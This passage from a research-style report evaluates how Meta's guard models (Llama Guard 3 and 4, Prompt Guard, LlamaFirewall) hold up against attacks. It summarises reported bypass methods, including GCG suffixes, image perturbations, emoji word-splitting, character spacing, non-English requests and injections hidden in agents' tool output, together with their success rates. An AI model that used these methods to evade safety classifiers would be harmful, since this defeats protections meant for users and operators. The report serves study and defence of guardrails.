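Llama Guard more than halved the success rates of GCG and of the jailbreaks collected online, but had almost no effect on requests in Bengali or attacks spread over several messages. The Bengali result is consistent with its developers' warning of weaker performance outside English. When the base model was Llama 3 8B, which resisted more of the attacks by itself, adding Llama Guard lowered the average end-to-end success rate only from 10.0% to 9.2%.

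In another test, splitting words with emojis raised the average share of prompts that passed Llama Guard from 70% to 90%. The first version therefore seems vulnerable to some disguised text. This is consistent with BitBypass, where only the second and third versions resisted the attack relatively well.

SelfGrader let through 18.5% of the prompts on average in the Vicuna tests, compared with 75% for Llama Guard, and it also had fewer false positives. Some of that lead may come from tuning, because Zhang and colleagues compared SelfGrader's settings on the same prompts they used to compare guards. With Llama 3 8B, the default settings let through 1.3% of the jailbreaks collected online, but changing one setting raised this to between 7.5% and 8.5%. The gap with Llama Guard is too large for tuning to explain all of it.

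In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 8B on nine sets of harmful prompts. It flagged 69.5% on average, while their own guard flagged 95.0%. Llama Guard flagged 97.2% of prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, but only 31.2% from JailbreakHub, which collects jailbreaks that people have shared online.

Even the HarmBench figure is weak evidence of how Llama Guard would handle disguised versions of the same requests. Qwen3Guard, a guard from Alibaba, did slightly better than Llama Guard on the plain requests, flagging 98.2%. Qi and colleagues then attacked Qwen3Guard with a system that combines disguises and learns from failed attempts. The system got 99.7% of the HarmBench requests past the guard, in fewer than three attempts per request on average. They did not run the attack on Llama Guard.

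Their own guard had an advantage in the comparison because they trained it on attacks from this system. When they tested it on types of attack left out of training, 26% still succeeded.

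## How Meta has tested and defended its guard models

Meta's most detailed published test of Llama Guard under attack is in the Llama Guard 3 Vision paper of November 2024. Chi and colleagues used two established white-box attacks, called PGD and GCG. PGD changes the pixels of an image, and GCG adds text. They ran each attack on a separate set of 100 harmful conversations.

The table gives the miss rates they measured. The last column converts these into bypass rates with the formula from the first section.

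| What the guard judged | What the attacker changed | Miss rate, no attack | Miss rate, under attack | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request with an image | The image, slightly | 21% | 70% | 62% |
| Request with an image | The image, without limit | 21% | 82% | 77% |
| Answer to a request with an image | The image, slightly | 6% | 22% | 17% |
| Answer to a request with an image | The image, without limit | 6% | 27% | 22% |
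| Text-only request | The request | 4% | 72% | 71% |
| Answer to a text-only request | The request | 16% | 30% | 17% |
| Answer to a text-only request | The answer | 16% | 75% | 70% |

The slight changes were meant to preserve what the image showed. With no limit, the attacker could replace the picture entirely, but this raised the miss rate by only 12 percentage points for requests and 5 for answers.

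These tests did not involve a chatbot, so they do not measure end-to-end success.

### Why response classification held up better

Changing the request or its image had much less effect when the guard was judging the answer. Chi and colleagues attribute this to the guard relying mainly on the answer in response classification. The request still had some influence, since the guard reads it as context.

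The last row of the table supports this explanation. Attackers who could change the answer itself bypassed Llama Guard 3 Vision 70% of the time, almost the same as the 71% for text-only requests. The advantage of response classification is that an attacker normally can't directly edit the text being judged.

Ambiguity also makes requests with images harder to judge, even without an attack. Chi and colleagues give the example of a user asking how to buy "this" and attaching a picture of several objects. In Meta's internal benchmark, the guard detected 92% of harmful answers but 62% of harmful requests, and it had fewer false positives on answers. In text-only conversations, response classification was more robust than request classification when the attacker changed only the request. Greater accuracy on ordinary content can't explain that result, because the guard missed more harmful answers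 than harmful requests before the attack.

A better attack might exceed the results that Chi and colleagues consider a reasonable upper bound, because they used existing attacks and limited the number of steps in each search. Most successful text attacks needed less than half of the allowed steps, which suggests that extra steps alone would not raise the results much.

They also left out attacks that make the guard flag harmless conversations, saying that this "does not seem to be a useful goal". Shi and colleagues later used their altered photographs to make the same model flag harmless conversations.

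### How hard it is to put misleading text in the answer

The 75% miss rate depends on getting optimised text into the chatbot's answer. Chi and colleagues argue that this is much harder in practice. The attacker has to either get past the base model's safety training and make it repeat text prepared before the answer is known, or find a universal perturbation that works on any answer.

PRP had done this against the original Llama Guard nine months earlier, using a universal perturbation. Chi and colleagues do not cite PRP or say whether the newer guard would resist it.

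Part of their argument still holds. The PRP tests on Llama Guard used base models without safety training, so the attacker had no refusals to overcome. An attacker who also needs a jailbreak has more ways to fail, particularly if the added text interferes with the jailbreak. STACK later got past both a safety-trained chatbot and its guard, although that guard was a prompted Gemma 2. These studies suggest that a determined attacker could make this work, but neither shows how often it would succeed against Llama Guard 3 Vision.

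### Meta's advice to developers

Chi and colleagues write that complete robustness to adversarial attacks is "considered impossible as of today". They describe the guard's main purpose as making chatbots safer in typical, benign use. They also present it as an extra layer of defense that an attacker must get past, along with the base model's training.

Chi and colleagues' first recommendation is to classify both requests and answers. If an attacker can change only the image or the request, the harmful answer still has to pass response classification, which missed at most 27% of answers in the image tests and 30% in the text tests, as the table shows. A system with both checks should do at least as well against the same attacks as response classification alone, but Chi and colleagues did not test the two together.

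For text attacks, they also suggest a perplexity filter, which flags text that is improbable under a language model, such as the odd strings that GCG tends to produce. They caution that a more sophisticated attack could probably evade the filter by also searching for more probable text. The filter would also do little against persuasive rewording, which produces fluent text.

Another recommendation is adversarial training, or adding examples of attacks to the guard's training data. Kanwat's later experiments with a related kind of retraining show its limits, since an adaptive search still beat a retrained guard.

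For applications where safety is critical, Chi and colleagues advise limiting the use of images or adding a separate guard that reads only text. They also recommend a base model with robust safety training. The paper includes no attack results with any of these defences, so it does not show how much each one would help.

### Llama Guard 4

Meta repeated the warning about attacks when it released Llama Guard 4 in April 2025. The model card on Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page says adversarial attacks or prompt injections could bypass the guard or alter its intended use. The card refers developers to Llama Prompt Guard 2 for detecting such attacks. Meta also invites them to report vulnerabilities, which it may address in future versions. Unlike the Llama Guard 3 Vision paper, the card gives no results from adversarial tests.

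The card does give results for ordinary harmful answers, with no attack involved. The guard caught 69% of them in English, 43% in seven other languages, and 41% in conversations with a single image. Its false positive rate in English was 11%.

Meta found that the new model matched or exceeded Llama Guard 3 overall. Meta's figures imply that Llama Guard 3 Vision caught only about 31% of harmful answers in conversations with a single image, but it had caught 92% in Meta's 2024 benchmark. The newer test's equal weighting of hazard categories can't explain the gap, because the model did much better than 31% in every category in 2024. The newer test set must be much harder or use different labelling standards. The miss rate from either benchmark is therefore a poor guide to what a developer will see in use.

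Meta also found in some internal tests that checking requests reduced harmful output more than checking answers did, but led to more refusals. A check on requests blocks a harmful question even if the chatbot would have answered it safely. These tests covered ordinary use, so the result doesn't conflict with the 2024 finding that response classification is harder to attack through the request.

The security company Protect AI reports an outside test of Llama Guard 4 in its *Llama 4 Series Vulnerability Assessment*. The guard blocked 66.2% of attack prompts sent to the chatbot Llama 4 Scout. It blocked 84.6% of those with adversarial text added at the end, but only 36.6% of attempts to make the chatbot reveal its developer's instructions. The low figure is partly because Meta did not train Llama Guard to catch such attempts, which fall outside its hazard categories. The 84.6% figure may be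 a poor guide to adaptive attacks, since Llama Guard 4 flagged none of the adaptive requests in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

### Prompt Guard, its bypass and its successor

Meta released Prompt Guard with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. It is a small classifier that detects jailbreaks and prompt injections. Its design differs from Llama Guard's, so a successful attack on one is not evidence that the other is vulnerable.

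Within days of Prompt Guard's release, the security company Robust Intelligence found that a simple formatting change defeated it. *Bypassing Meta’s LLaMA Classifier* (2024) describes the company's test on 450 malicious prompts. Prompt Guard detected all of them in their original form but only one after the change, a bypass rate of 99.8%. The researchers had compared the classifier with the Microsoft model from which Meta built it, and noticed that Meta's training had barely changed how it represented single letters. That training therefore did little to help the classifier detect attacks in text broken into small pieces.

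Robust Intelligence reported the flaw to Meta and wrote that Meta had acknowledged it and was working on a fix. SC Magazine repeated this account without a separate statement from Meta. The magazine also reported that ChatGPT and Claude could understand a reformatted malicious prompt but refused to comply. The 99.8% figure therefore measures how often the attack fooled the classifier, and is weak evidence of how often it would have worked on a chatbot.

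Meta had made a similar point in the original model card, which is reproduced on Microsoft's *Prompt Guard 86M* page. It argued that the classifier was usually worth deploying because an attack had to get past both the classifier and the underlying chatbot, and because less motivated attackers tend to use common techniques that are easy to detect. The formatting change weakens the second reason, since it required no special skill and anyone could copy it once it was public.

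The first Prompt Guard was still vulnerable to character changes in 2025. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, tested it on 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks. Across 12 ways of altering characters, injections evaded it 70% of the time and jailbreaks 73%. Replacing or misspelling selected words worked only 3% of the time for injections and 13% for jailbreaks. Of the five detectors compared, it was the most resistant to word changes in injections. Its main weakness therefore seems to have been how it handled unusual characters. Mindgard, where the researchers work, disclosed the problem to Meta on 11 March 2025 and published it two days later, according to its *Meta Prompt Guard Guardrail Evasion* (2025).

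Meta released Prompt Guard 2 the following month. According to the model card on Hugging Face's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* page, Meta changed how the classifier splits text into tokens to resist attacks that insert spaces or break up words. Meta also added training data, including data from its own attacks on earlier versions, and changed the training method to reduce false positives.

In Meta's tests, Prompt Guard 2 caught far more attacks than the first Prompt Guard, though these attacks were not designed to beat the new version. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the first Prompt Guard caught 21.2% of jailbreaks in a private English benchmark, while the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% and the smaller version 88.7%. Meta attributes the gain mainly to the new training method. It still warns in the model card that attackers may develop methods specifically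 to avoid detection. In June 2025, *Tokenization Confusion* (Chester, 2025) showed that the new way of handling spaces could itself be exploited.

### LlamaFirewall and the move to agents

Meta also included Prompt Guard 2 in LlamaFirewall, an open-source security system for AI agents, which are models that take actions such as editing code or reading email. The system combines Prompt Guard 2 with a tool that audits an agent's reasoning for signs of manipulation and another that checks the agent's code for security flaws. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) argue that safety training and chatbot guards do not fully address the risks from agents, which act on web pages and messages that an attacker may have written. They describe the system as a "final layer of defense" and report that Meta uses it in production.

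Engineers at Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, tested the system soon after its release. Cyber Security News reports that half of their 100 attack prompts got through, including some in Turkish and some with disguised or invisible characters. Turkish is not among the eight languages in which Meta evaluated Prompt Guard 2, so the Turkish failures may reflect limited language coverage more than vulnerability to disguised text. Trendyol reported its findings to Meta on 5 May 2025, and by 3 June Meta had closed the report as "informative" without paying a bounty.

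Llama Guard is also poorly suited to monitoring agents. Promptfoo's *LLM Guardrail Benchmark Lies* describes research in which detection rates for Llama Guard 3 8B and Prompt Guard 2 fell as low as 7% to 37% on attacks involving agents' tools or instructions hidden in outside material. Llama Guard 3's input format is designed for messages that alternate between a user and a chatbot, and has no place for tool output. A developer would have to rearrange an agent's conversation before the guard could classify it.

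In October 2025, Meta published *Agents Rule of Two*, a framework for designing safer agents. Meta promises that the framework "deterministically" reduces the severity of security risks when developers follow it. Classifiers cannot offer that assurance because they will always miss some attacks.

### Meta's public responses and support in 2026

Meta does not appear to have replied publicly to PRP, and the Llama Guard 4 model card does not mention it. Kanwat had received no reply about the prompt injection attack on Llama Guard when that paper was published. Meta is known to have responded to two outside reports, from Robust Intelligence and Trendyol, and both concerned Prompt Guard or LlamaFirewall. It may have replied to other researchers privately or used their findings in training.

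Meta's documentation still calls Llama Guard 4 "our latest safeguard model", and Meta does not seem to have announced an end to support. But it has not released a newer version since inviting reports of vulnerabilities, so developers who want a guard trained against the newer attacks have to retrain Llama Guard 4 themselves or choose another model.

The hosting company Groq stopped offering Llama Guard 4 on 5 March 2026, nine months after withdrawing Llama Guard 3 in its favour, according to Groq's *Model Deprecation* page. Groq recommends replacing it with an OpenAI guard that reasons about a policy supplied by the developer. Groq did not mention attacks as a reason, and it retired several of Meta's chatbots in the same year, so the decision is weak evidence about Llama Guard's robustness. Developers can still download the weights and run the guard elsewhere.

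Older versions can also stay in use long after a replacement is available. Meta tells developers to move to Prompt Guard 2 but still hosts the first version, *Prompt Guard 86M*. The model's public record shows about 4.5 million downloads over an unspecified period. Automated systems may account for many of them, but some applications probably still rely on this classifier, even though a way to bypass it has been public since 2024.
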